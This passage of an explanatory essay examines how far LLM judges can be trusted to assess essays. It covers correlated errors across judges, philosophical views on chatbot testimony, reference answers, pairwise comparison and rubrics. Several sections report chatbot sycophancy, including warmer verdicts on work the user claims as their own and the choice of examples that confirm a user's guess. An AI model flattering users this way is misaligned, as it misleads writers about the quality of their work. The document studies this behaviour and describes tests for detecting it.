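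Asking the same model again is close to the second case. Its answers do vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agrees with itself 86% of the time when the software samples tokens fairly freely, compared with 76% agreement between different judges. But repeating the question only makes the model's usual answer clearer. If a model wrongly praises a particular essay in 60% of its replies, the majority of five replies will be wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 replies about 98% of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes judges that repeat their own verdicts almost perfectly but strongly favour whichever answer comes first.

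The loss can be expressed in votes. If r is the average correlation between the judges' errors, then n judges are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled individual judges repeatedly on pairs of answers in which the worse one looks better on the surface. For Qwen3 models, the errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. For MiniMax models, the correlation was around 0.7, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.3. Using different models with the same prompt did not make the errors independent either.

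*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much mixing models helps. Nine models from seven developers decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority among 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.18 votes. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

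When all nine judges on the panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel's figures imply an accuracy of only about 63% on the remaining items.

Adding models sometimes helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt beat each of its members, though it was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and at 0.34 between families. A writer who wants another machine opinion is therefore better off trying another company's model before rewording the question to the first.

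Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

The closest evidence to essay feedback comes from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). It compared JEV, the cheap judge that returns only probabilities, with three language models on the same 5,003 judgements of essays by English learners, dialogues, chatbot replies and other texts. Rao and Callison-Burch took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections with graded scales. The three models gave 252 verdicts on those 84 cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated JEV's wrong answer, even though JEV writes out no reasoning and so might have made different mistakes from models that do. If the errors were independent, about 50.3% of the verdicts would have repeated JEV's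 answer, allowing for how often each model gave the same answer to similar items. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors.

Some of these "errors" are debatable. Of JEV's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed, so the models may have shared a defensible minority view. On the learner essays, most of the repetition came from shared severity, since all four judges scored well below the human raters and rarely gave the top levels. Their average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.38 with each other and 0.18 with the human raters. A writer who collected verdicts from all four could easily mistake this shared severity for a consensus about the essay.

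### How flattery misleads a rational reader

The likelihood ratio assumes that the writer knows how the evidence came about. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens when someone reasons perfectly but is mistaken about this. In their model, a person has a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h, picks one of them, h*, in proportion to those probabilities, and tells the chatbot. A neutral source would reply with examples drawn from the world. The sycophantic chatbot replies with an example d drawn from the world as it would be if h* were true. The person takes d for a neutral example and updates. Averaged over the possible choices of h* and the possible examples, the new probability of h is:

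Σ_d [p(d | h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d | h′) p(h′)] × Σ_h* p(d | h*) p(h*) = Σ_d p(d | h) p(h) = p(h)

The sum over h* equals the sum in the denominator, so the two cancel. The average belief across a population of such people would therefore not change. But each person keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess, and becomes surer of it.

An invented example shows how strong the effect is. A novelist thinks her prose is equally likely to be excellent or ordinary. She assumes that 80% of passages are vivid in excellent prose and 40% in ordinary prose. She tells a chatbot that she thinks her prose is excellent, and it discusses eight vivid passages and two flat ones, the mix she would expect if she were right. She believes it picked them at random. Each vivid passage doubles the odds that her prose is excellent and each flat one divides them by three, so the odds become 2⁸ / 3², or about 28 to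 1, and she is now 97% sure. If the prose is in fact ordinary, the selection has misled her even if the chatbot described every passage accurately. Ten random passages would typically have included four vivid ones, which would have left her only 2% sure that her prose was excellent.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a guessing game. Each person saw the sequence 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind it and rated their confidence out of 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more sequences, and they guessed and rated their confidence again after each one. The rule was that all three numbers were even, though many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two".

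| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chose sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Was told to be agreeable | 11.8% | not reported |
| Chose sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Had no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random sequences did far better than either, although Batista and Griffiths had not planned the comparison with the ordinary chatbot. More people in the random group also dropped out before the final rating (16.1%, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group). The difference between confirming and contradicting sequences in helping people find the rule could be due to chance, but the difference in people's confidence is clear. The explicitly agreeable chatbot did no worse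 than the ordinary one, which suggests that the choice of examples did more harm than a flattering tone.

A number game is very different from an essay, which has no hidden rule to find. The mechanism applies best to requests like "What is working well here?", because they ask the chatbot to select strengths. The proof also assumes that the person doesn't know how the chatbot selects. A novelist who expects it to find eight vivid passages in any manuscript should give them a likelihood ratio of 1, which would leave her estimate at 50%.

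### Testimony, instrument or empty talk

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for the source of beliefs we hold because another person told us something, and they disagree about whether a chatbot can give it. An article in The Conversation explains that a person who says it is raining takes responsibility for that being true, and a listener can feel betrayed if it isn't, whereas someone whose automatic sprinkler fails can only be disappointed. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) finds that the usual refusal to count machines assumes a testifier must intend to convey something, be open to blame as a rational and responsible agent, and be a possible object of trust. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds that readers care about the mind behind the words, and that chatbot text, as of 2025, lacks the relevant kind of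 mind behind it.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) takes the more moderate position that a model inherits traces of human testimony from its training text but not the standing of someone who testifies. On this view, a chatbot's praise for a book derives from what reviewers wrote about other books, and none of those reviewers vouches for this one. Checking can begin when a person or an institution takes up the output.

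A writer could instead treat the chatbot as an instrument. In *The Inconsistency Critique*, Petruzella (2026) borrows a distinction between informants, whom we question and hold to account, and mere sources such as thermometers, which we check for calibration but not for honesty. Petruzella is writing about what AI systems say about their inner states, but he observes that people generally treat chatbots as informants. They argue with them and take "You're right, I was mistaken" for a real correction. A writer who talks a chatbot out of a criticism is treating it as an informant, and may come away believing that the criticism has been answered.

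Neither category fits very well. Freiman (2023) rejected both. He argued that theories of instruments deal with signs such as the position of a needle, whereas chatbots produce sentences, and that theories of testimony assume a human speaker. He later proposed a separate category, "AI-testimony". In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that a chatbot's output is literally meaningless and that users engage in a kind of make-believe. He holds that they can still learn about the world from it, as they can from scientific instruments.

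Some philosophers take a harsher view and call everything chatbots write "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk produced without concern for whether it is true. They include the parts that happen to be right, because training aims at convincing text. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly holds that a model's output can match human judgement even though the process that produces it is not a form of judgement.

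Output from a model with no concern for truth can still be useful evidence, as a thermometer's reading is. Freiman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls recorded railway announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who discovers that an announcement is recorded still has good grounds for believing it. Even people may not need to be sincere for others to learn from them. In a much-discussed case, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, pupils learn about evolution from a creationist teacher who doesn't believe her own lessons.

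The reply works only for reliable sources, though. Passengers believe the announcement because trains generally leave from the platform it names. A writer rarely has such a record for a chatbot's verdicts, and if those verdicts are more favourable when the writer hopes for praise, they need correcting before anyone relies on them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, some philosophers think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, while others think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. This dispute matters less in practice when the speaker is a chatbot, because its known tendency to flatter authors is a reason for doubt, so even the more trusting view calls for a check.

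The same article raises a difficulty that would remain even if the chatbot were perfectly sincere. A friend's word justifies believing that the taco truck is open, but it is much less clear that it can justify believing that the mural on its side is beautiful. If people have to see beauty for themselves, a critic's word alone can't justify believing that an essay is beautifully written. The critic can still show the writer the sentence that makes it so, and the writer can judge it firsthand. The difficulty doesn't apply to a forecast that the jury will like the essay, which is an ordinary claim about what some people will do.

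### Tests a writer can run

Chatbots tend to be warmer about work that the user claims to have written. The simplest test for this is to present the essay neutrally, for example as one of several submissions, and compare the reply with the one the chatbot gives when the user claims the essay. Presenting it as someone else's work and showing contempt for it would bias the reply the other way. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, uses three versions of a question: one without any opinion, one with a third party's opinion and one with the user's own. A writer could adapt this by asking each time for the chance that a jury will shortlist the essay. Suppose the answers are 30% with no opinion, 40% when "a colleague" expects it to succeed and 60% when the writer does. In log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the first increase is 0.44 and the second is 0.81. A colleague's opinion might be real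 evidence about the essay, so the first increase could be reasonable, but the second is harder to justify. The test shows how much the verdict depends on who expects the essay to succeed, but not whether the 30% was right.

A writer can test a verdict by damaging the essay on purpose, for example by removing the paragraph that answers the main objection or putting the paragraphs in a worse order, and submitting the result in a separate conversation. If the verdict stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that feature, and praise for the essay's "rigorous structure" was empty. It is best to test one kind of damage at a time, and subtle damage is a better test than gross damage, which models often notice. Each version needs several runs because scores vary by chance. A drop shows only that the model responds to the fault, not that the original essay was good, since a poor essay can also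 get worse.

**Submitting texts of known quality.** This is the only one of the four tests that estimates the likelihood ratio. The writer collects, for example, ten essays that a competition shortlisted and ten that it rejected, all too obscure for the model to recognise, and asks the model about each in the same words. If it praises nine of the shortlisted essays and eight of the rejected ones, the ratio is about 1.1 and its praise can be ignored. The estimate is rough with samples this small, since eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But if the model praises all ten rejected essays, the true rate is very probably above 74%, and even a model that praised every excellent essay would then have a ratio below 1.35.

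A long conversation with a chatbot shows what the writer hopes to hear, and the chatbot has often helped write the text. Asking again in a new conversation, with memory and personalisation switched off, shows how much that history affected the verdict, but it doesn't remove the model's other biases.

In September 2025 a researcher combined two of these tests in advice for people who believed a chatbot had helped them make a scientific breakthrough. Many of them had spent weeks with a chatbot that kept confirming their theory. The researcher advised them to take the work to a different leading model, preferably from a new account, and ask for critical analysis without revealing whose work it was. The researcher also advised them to decide how much weight to give the answer before reading it, and to resist taking a critical answer back to the first chatbot, which would probably explain it away.

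When a reader asked whether this worked, the researcher tried the prompt on three posts that a discussion forum had rejected, using two models for each. Both models judged two of the posts to have little scientific validity. They disagreed about the third, a jargon-heavy plan for building general AI. One accepted it as a measured plan, and the other judged its central leap to be unjustified. The researcher, who also couldn't dismiss the third post on a quick reading, considered these results fairly reasonable.

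The trial used only three posts, all of them rejected, so it gives a rough idea of how often the prompt produces criticism of weak work but no idea of how often it does so for good work. A model that condemned everything would have scored at least as well. Running the same prompt on three accepted posts would have begun to measure the second rate, which is needed to calculate the ratio.

Another reader tried the prompt on his draft essay about ageing and cancer, which he described as crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity and 2 out of 10 for novelty, which was closest to his own opinion. Newer models have replaced both, so a writer who wants to use the prompt now would have to test it again on known texts.

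## Does giving the model something to compare with improve its verdict?

A writer can find out how reliable a chatbot's praise is by testing it on shortlisted and rejected essays. The writer can also put such essays in the prompt with the new one, either to show the model a standard or to ask it whether the new essay is better.

### Judging with a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models as judges on 1,385 pairs of texts, mostly chatbot answers and summaries. People had already chosen the better text in each pair. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the judges, wrote a reference answer for each instruction. The judges saw every pair in both orders.

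With a plain prompt and no reference, the judges agreed with the human choice 72.3% of the time. A more careful prompt raised this to 73.7%. When the prompt also included the reference and explained how to use it, agreement reached 79.1%. The explanation mattered, because an older prompt that supplied the reference with little guidance reached only 74.0%. The judges' agreement with each other also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. Judges that are right more often will agree with each other more, so this rise is not separate evidence that references help.

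Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral-7B went from 47.0% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B went only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o went from 86.9% to 87.6% using references it had written itself. A reference mainly supplies knowledge the judge lacks, so the leading chatbots of late 2026 may gain little from one unless it contains information that is new to them.

An earlier study, *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), found that references written by people helped judge models more than references written by GPT-4-Turbo. With human references, Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with human raters rose from 66.2% to 67.9%, about the same as the raters' agreement with each other. The benefit varied by task and judge. On requests to write something, such as a poem about tacos, Llama-3.1-70B's agreement rose from 64.1% to 70.3%, but GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did slightly worse with a reference.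 On brainstorming, Llama-3.1-70B also did worse with a reference.

Lyu and colleagues also asked the judges to compare model-written answers directly with the human answers, and every judge strongly preferred the model-written ones. The human answers were still useful as a reference for comparing two other texts. A writer with two drafts and an admired published essay might therefore do better to ask which draft comes closer to the essay's standard than to ask whether either draft is better than the essay, especially if a chatbot has polished the drafts.

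### Why an essay has no answer key

References help most when a question has one right answer. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about a type of solar cell, with answers computed from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Judge models marked 4,530 answers from six question-answering systems as right or wrong.

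With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 2.3% of the right ones. Without it, those rates rose to 11.1% and 30.7%, and Cohen's kappa fell from 0.982 to 0.557. Giving the judge up to eight passages from the research literature raised kappa only to 0.576, because eight passages aren't enough to check a median over hundreds of devices. Without the key, the smaller Qwen3-14B's kappa fell to 0.087, and it gave first place to a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time.

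An answer key works for a question about solar cells because every right answer has to match it. Some claims in an essay can be checked against a key too, such as the budget figure in the essay on free buses, but the quality of the whole essay can't, because a reference essay shows only one way of being good. Two excellent essays on free buses might share no arguments, and a dull essay might make nearly all the same points as the best one.

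A judge that treats a reference as an answer key will therefore penalise originality. The most accurate prompt that Shi and colleagues tested tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, and another asks which answer resembles the reference more. These instructions make sense for a question about how to pay taxes. But an essay on free buses might point out that they would also be faster, because nobody would queue to pay the driver. If the reference essay doesn't make this point, the judge could mark the writer down for her best idea.

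Shi and colleagues left brainstorming and open questions out of one of their collections, partly because these are more subjective, so the 79.1% is weak evidence of how references work for such tasks. A writer could reduce the risk by choosing a reference on a different subject, such as last year's winning essay, and telling the model to compare the quality of the argument and prose but not the content, though none of these experiments tested this approach.

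### Essays with scores attached

Example essays with human scores also show the model how raters use the scale. Earlier research reviewed by Rangel and Davalos found that adding such examples to the prompt substantially improves agreement with human raters, while making the rubric more detailed often does not.

The improvement may be limited to how high or low the model marks, as it was in the test on 55 physics essays. Without scored examples, the models marked too low. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* suggests that, with the examples, they inferred where marks usually fall. A model can do that without being able to tell a good essay from a bad one.

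The choice and order of examples can also bias the scores. In *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2024) had six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score 72 essays by learners of English. The prompts contained up to three scored examples, in every possible sequence of high, medium and low. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores when the last example was a high-scoring essay and lower scores when it was a low-scoring one. For the January 2024 version, Yoshida's coefficients imply a difference of about 0.4 points on a five-point scale between these two endings, given the same mix of examples. For the most accurate version of GPT-4, the difference was only about 0.06 points. Some versions also tended to give scores closer to whichever score was most common among the examples.

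OpenAI has long since replaced these models, and the effect may be smaller in current ones, as it already was in GPT-4. You can easily check for it by reversing the order of the examples and asking again in a new conversation.

Examples may work better if they resemble the essay being scored. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) compared two ways of choosing three examples for GPT-4. Choosing the essays closest in meaning to the new one consistently worked better than randomly choosing essays of varying quality. Adding more examples brought diminishing returns.

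### Choosing instead of scoring

Asking which of two texts is better avoids having to define what a score of 4 means. People also seem to find comparing easier than scoring. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human annotators judged texts that the researchers had made better or worse. The annotators' rankings from comparisons had an average rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for their rankings from expert-written rubrics. The gap was much smaller on a second measure, based on how often the better version won, where comparisons scored 0.669 and rubrics 0.542. A typical comparison took 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 minutes for the rubric.

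No More Marking, an organisation that runs writing assessments for schools, switched its AI marking to comparisons. Its article *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports that models marking pupils' work one piece at a time made baffling errors and often disagreed with the human consensus, and that comparisons worked much better. In one project covered by Schools Week, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions about which of two pieces was better. Human judges had agreed with each other 87% of the time in the organisation's previous assessment of the same age group. By February 2026, No More Marking had used a mixture of human and AI comparisons on nearly half a million pieces, according to its article *Solving marking at scale!* (2026). The organisation is describing its own service, but Shibata and Miyamura also found that language models' comparisons matched human essay scores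 better than their direct scores did.

Comparisons also reduce the differences between judges. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated how reliably a single judge could rank chatbots if it assessed unlimited answers from each. A reliability of 1 means that another judge would produce the same ranking. The estimate was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the questions, when current judges scored answers from 0 to 5, and 0.986 when judges compared pairs of answers in both orders. These figures measure agreement between judges, who could all agree on the wrong ranking.

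### From wins to strengths

The *Bradley-Terry model* turns wins and losses into a scale. It gives each text a strength s and assumes that the chance of one text beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

Preference models use the same formula. *Is GPT-4 Alone Sufficient for Automated Essay Scoring?* (2024) applied it to school essays, with GPT-4 choosing the winner of each pair. If two essays are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. The stronger essay's chance is 73% if their strengths differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2.

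The formula also works backwards. If a new essay wins 7 out of 10 comparisons with an anchor essay, the estimated difference is:

s_new − s_anchor = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

With only ten comparisons, a result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the difference in strength could be anywhere from −0.6 to 2.6.

The meaning of the 0.85 also depends on who made the ten choices. It describes how opinion divides if ten readers each chose once, but how consistently one model prefers the new essay if that model answered ten times. If the model chose the new essay every time, the calculated difference would be infinite, even if the essay were only slightly better.

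In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two OpenAI models often chose a winner when they compared two answers, even though they gave the answers similar scores separately. Those scores differed by an average of 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. Each model compared each of 29 pairs 50 times. On most pairs it nearly always gave the same verdict, but on eight it went against its usual choice more than 20% of the time. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

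### A ladder of anchor essays

With several anchor essays at different levels, a writer can convert wins into a position on a human scale. Suppose human raters have given four anchors scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the model has compared the anchors with each other to establish their strengths. The strength of the 4 is set at zero, since only differences matter. The model then compares a new essay with each anchor ten times, five times in each order. The figures are invented:

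| Anchor's human score | Anchor's strength | Wins for the new essay | Wins expected if s = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.5 | 10 | 9.7 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 9 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3.4 |

The best estimate of the new essay's strength is the value of s at which the expected number of wins equals the actual number, 29:

10 × [σ(s + 2.5) + σ(s + 1.2) + σ(s) + σ(s − 1.5)] = 29

This gives s ≈ 0.86, which is 57% of the way from the anchor scored 4 to the anchor scored 5, so the essay scores about 4.6. The last step assumes that the score rises linearly with s between those two anchors. Cut-points learned from a larger set of human scores would avoid that assumption.

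The ladder works only if the model ranks the anchors as the human raters did. If it consistently prefers the 3 to the 4, it isn't following the raters' standard, and the 4.6 isn't a reliable estimate of the score they would give. Even when the ladder works, it only places the essay among these four. It doesn't show that an essay above the 4 is worth publishing, unless someone knows what happened to essays like the 4.

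The anchor that scored 2 adds little to the estimate, because almost any competent essay would beat it. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found the same problem when ranking chatbots by comparing them all with a single anchor. Of the 22 anchors it tested, the strongest and weakest chatbots made poor ones, because nearly all the others lost to the strongest and beat the weakest. The choice of anchor affected the results about as much as the choice of judge.

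*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) used a smaller ladder of three anchors (weak, medium and strong) to assess answers to questions. It compared each answer with each anchor twice, once in each order. The score for each anchor was (wins + ½ × ties) / 2, which can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

Without anchors, the number of comparisons grows quickly. A set of 100 essays makes 4,950 pairs, so judges can compare only some of them. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study which found that counting wins works almost as well as the Bradley-Terry model when judges compare every pair. Bradley-Terry does slightly better when they compare only some pairs, because it accounts for how strong each opponent was.

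### Swapped orders and circular preferences

Judge models often favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. Anand found that the same chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the texts in opposite orders, and combine the answers.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which compares sections of research papers, counts conflicting answers as a tie, as Shibata and Miyamura did. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the judge's probabilities across the two orders. If a judge gives essay A an 80% chance of being the better one when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 60%. The first method would count this as a tie, while the second would slightly favour A.

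A judge that gives the same answer in both orders can still be wrong. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) describes a judge that kept its preference about creative quality on 83% of 30 pairs when the order changed, but agreed with a human reviewer on only 40% of them. The sample is small, and because ties were allowed, 40% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

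Preferences can also form a cycle. A judge might prefer essay A to B for its argument, B to C for its style, and C to A for its evidence. No set of strengths can reproduce these choices, because A would have to be stronger than itself. If the three preferences are equally firm, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three essays the same strength.

Qian and colleagues measure how often this happens by counting the cycles among all groups of three texts. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the groups, so a rate near 25% suggests the judge has no consistent ranking. A single cycle among three drafts is less worrying, because it may mean that the drafts are about equally good or that the writer needs to decide whether argument or style matters more.

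### Weighting a panel of judges

Some judges are more consistent than others, and a panel can give them more weight. Qian and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry model by adding a number d for each judge k:

P_k(A beats B) = σ((s_A − s_B) / d_k)

If A is stronger than B by 1, a judge with a d of 0.5 should give A an 88% chance of winning, and a judge with a d of 2 should give it only 62%. The software finds the strengths and values of d that best fit all the judges' probabilities. A judge with a large d has less influence on the ranking. The method needs no human scores because it estimates each judge's reliability from how clearly and consistently its choices fit a common ranking.

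Qian and colleagues tried this with eight small open models on news summaries that people had rated. They measured the rank correlation between each method's ranking and the human one:

| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Averaging the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley-Terry, equal weights | 0.494 |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted judges | 0.505 |
| Best single judge, Bradley-Terry | 0.504 |

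Most of the improvement came from the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the weighted panel was hardly better than its best member, Gemma-2-9B. The weighting is still useful when there are no human ratings to identify the best judge. On these summaries, the estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched the human ratings.

The correlation between estimated reliability and freedom from cycles was higher, at 0.90, so the method mainly rewards consistency. If most of the panel consistently prefers longer essays, the weighted ranking will also place longer essays higher, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that no method can detect this without human judgements. Their method also requires token probabilities, which leading commercial models often don't provide.

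### When comparing works worse

Comparison makes small differences easier to notice, including irrelevant ones. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one a judge had liked less, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the four open models they tested compared the two answers directly, the models switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When the models scored each answer separately, the preference changed in only 9%.

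Separate scores may have changed less partly because they are less sensitive to any difference, good or bad. But Tripathi and colleagues also used pairs of answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well, so the right verdict was a tie. The judges gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of these pairs when they scored the answers separately. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the prompt offered that option.

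Comparison can also reduce accuracy when the worse text looks better on the surface. In *The Comparative Trap* (2024), GPT-3.5 judged 46.1% of 319 such pairs correctly when it scored each answer separately and 42.3% when it compared them. When it reasoned before comparing, accuracy fell to 29.5%.

The 11 judges that Shi and colleagues tested showed a similar pattern on the same 319 deceptive pairs, with 65.0% accuracy for separate scores and 61.7% for comparisons. Over all five collections, however, comparison was more accurate, at 72.3% against 67.8%. When the judges were given a reference, comparison became the more accurate method on the deceptive pairs too, rising to 74.9% while separate scoring rose to 71.7%.

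*The Comparative Trap* tested another remedy, in which the judge analyses each answer separately and then uses both analyses to compare them. Its most successful form raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the deceptive pairs to 59.9%. When Shi and colleagues tried the method without a reference, their judges' accuracy on those pairs rose from 61.7% to 71.5%. A writer with two drafts can do something similar by asking for each draft's faults in a separate conversation, then giving the model both drafts and both lists and asking which draft is better.

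## Do rubrics, quoted evidence and outside checks improve the verdict?

The faults a model lists in a draft depend on what it counts as a fault. A writer can partly define this beforehand by supplying a rubric. The writer can also ask the model to quote the passages it based each score on, and check the draft's facts against outside sources.

### What a rubric leaves open

A rubric lists the qualities to be judged and usually the number of levels for each, but it rarely defines where one level ends and the next begins. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces parts of the official six-point rubric for a large collection of American school essays. A 4 requires "adequate mastery" and a 5 "reasonably consistent mastery". Trained raters can learn the difference from sample essays, but the rubric alone doesn't give a model enough information to tell them apart.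 Estonia's national exams have the same problem. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports that several descriptions in the rubric need subjective interpretation, which is hard for both human raters and models.

Raters may also follow unwritten conventions, which Rao and Callison-Burch suggest as a possible reason why all four of their judges were severe in six of seven collections. The raters had also worked from differently worded instructions. Another judge, Perplexity's Decider, read the same criteria and matched the human score on learners' essays about as often as a human rater did (51.0% compared with 51.4%). So a model can sometimes follow the raters' standard closely without a better rubric.

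The choice of criteria affects the total score too. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, three undergraduates scored six student essays and 24 model-written ones on a 100-point Korean rubric. The model-written essays averaged 18.35 points more and clearly led on formal features. The students' essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, but the undergraduates agreed only weakly on these criteria. Giving creativity more points would therefore help the students but make the total depend more on who was scoring.

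### Why more detail often fails to help

*Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2025) tested whether longer descriptions of each score level help, using 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an exam for learners of English. Four older models scored the essays with the official 375-word rubric, a 78-word version of it, or no rubric.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 70B, the full rubric raised QWK by less than 0.01 over the short one. For GPT-4o-mini, it made no significant difference. All three models did better with either rubric than with none. Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse as the rubric got longer, because it gave higher scores. The expert scores had only three levels, with 4s and 5s both counted as "high", so the test couldn't show whether a detailed rubric helps a model tell a 4 from a 5.

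Even scored examples don't help every model. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had two models score school essays on one criterion at a time, which can reduce halo. On one assignment, adding context and three scored essays raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with human scores for word choice from 0.452 to 0.554, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.547 to 0.507. Splitting an overall judgement into criteria didn't reliably improve agreement with human scores either.

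Another option is to rewrite only the unclear parts of a rubric. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) split rubrics into short clauses and identified those on which five current judge models disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without seeing any human scores. On news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges by 0.069, from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577. Rewriting the same number of other clauses produced no such gain, so the improvement depended on choosing the disputed ones.

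Agreement with the human experts did not detectably change (estimated difference in rank correlation -0.007, 95% interval -0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement. The judges of the summaries apparently came to interpret the rubric more like one another, but no more like the experts. Rewording a rubric until three chatbots agree may likewise make their verdicts more consistent without bringing them closer to those of experts.

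### Levels or yes-or-no questions

A checklist avoids the problem of defining levels. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), people divide a quality like fluency into parts and write a yes-or-no question for each, such as whether all the words are spelled correctly. GPT-4o adds more questions and removes any that overlap or don't fit. A judge model answers them all, and the score is the share of yes answers, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75.

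Lee and colleagues tested 12 judge models on news summaries and chatbot dialogue. On the summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.09 with an established 1-to-5 scoring prompt to 0.48 with the checklist. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.32 to 0.50 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.51 to 0.52 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 0.52 to 0.55 for Mistral-Large. The checklist therefore did more to make the judges agree with each other than to bring the better ones closer to human ratings.

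A simple count also treats every question as equally important. An essay that fails only "Does the essay support its main claim?" would still score 0.95 on a list of 20 questions. Lee and colleagues add that yes-or-no answers work less well for longer texts, because the first half may be clear and the second half muddled.

The checklist method did poorly on essays. When Hong and colleagues tried it on American school essays, GPT-4o's QWK was 0.447, compared with 0.443 when the model gave only an overall score. On essays by learners of English, the checklist did worse than an overall score with all four models they tested.

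Checklists may help more when a judge compares two texts than when it scores one. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested six ways of generating checklists on eight judge models. They used a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts conflicted. This made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of method and judge when the judges compared answers, and in none when they scored single answers. No method was best for every judge.

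Many of the questions that did not help predict human scores still resembled questions people had written, so they may have been reasonable criteria that the human raters applied inconsistently. A writer can therefore learn something from a "no" to "Does the essay explain who would pay?" even if the total score is unreliable.

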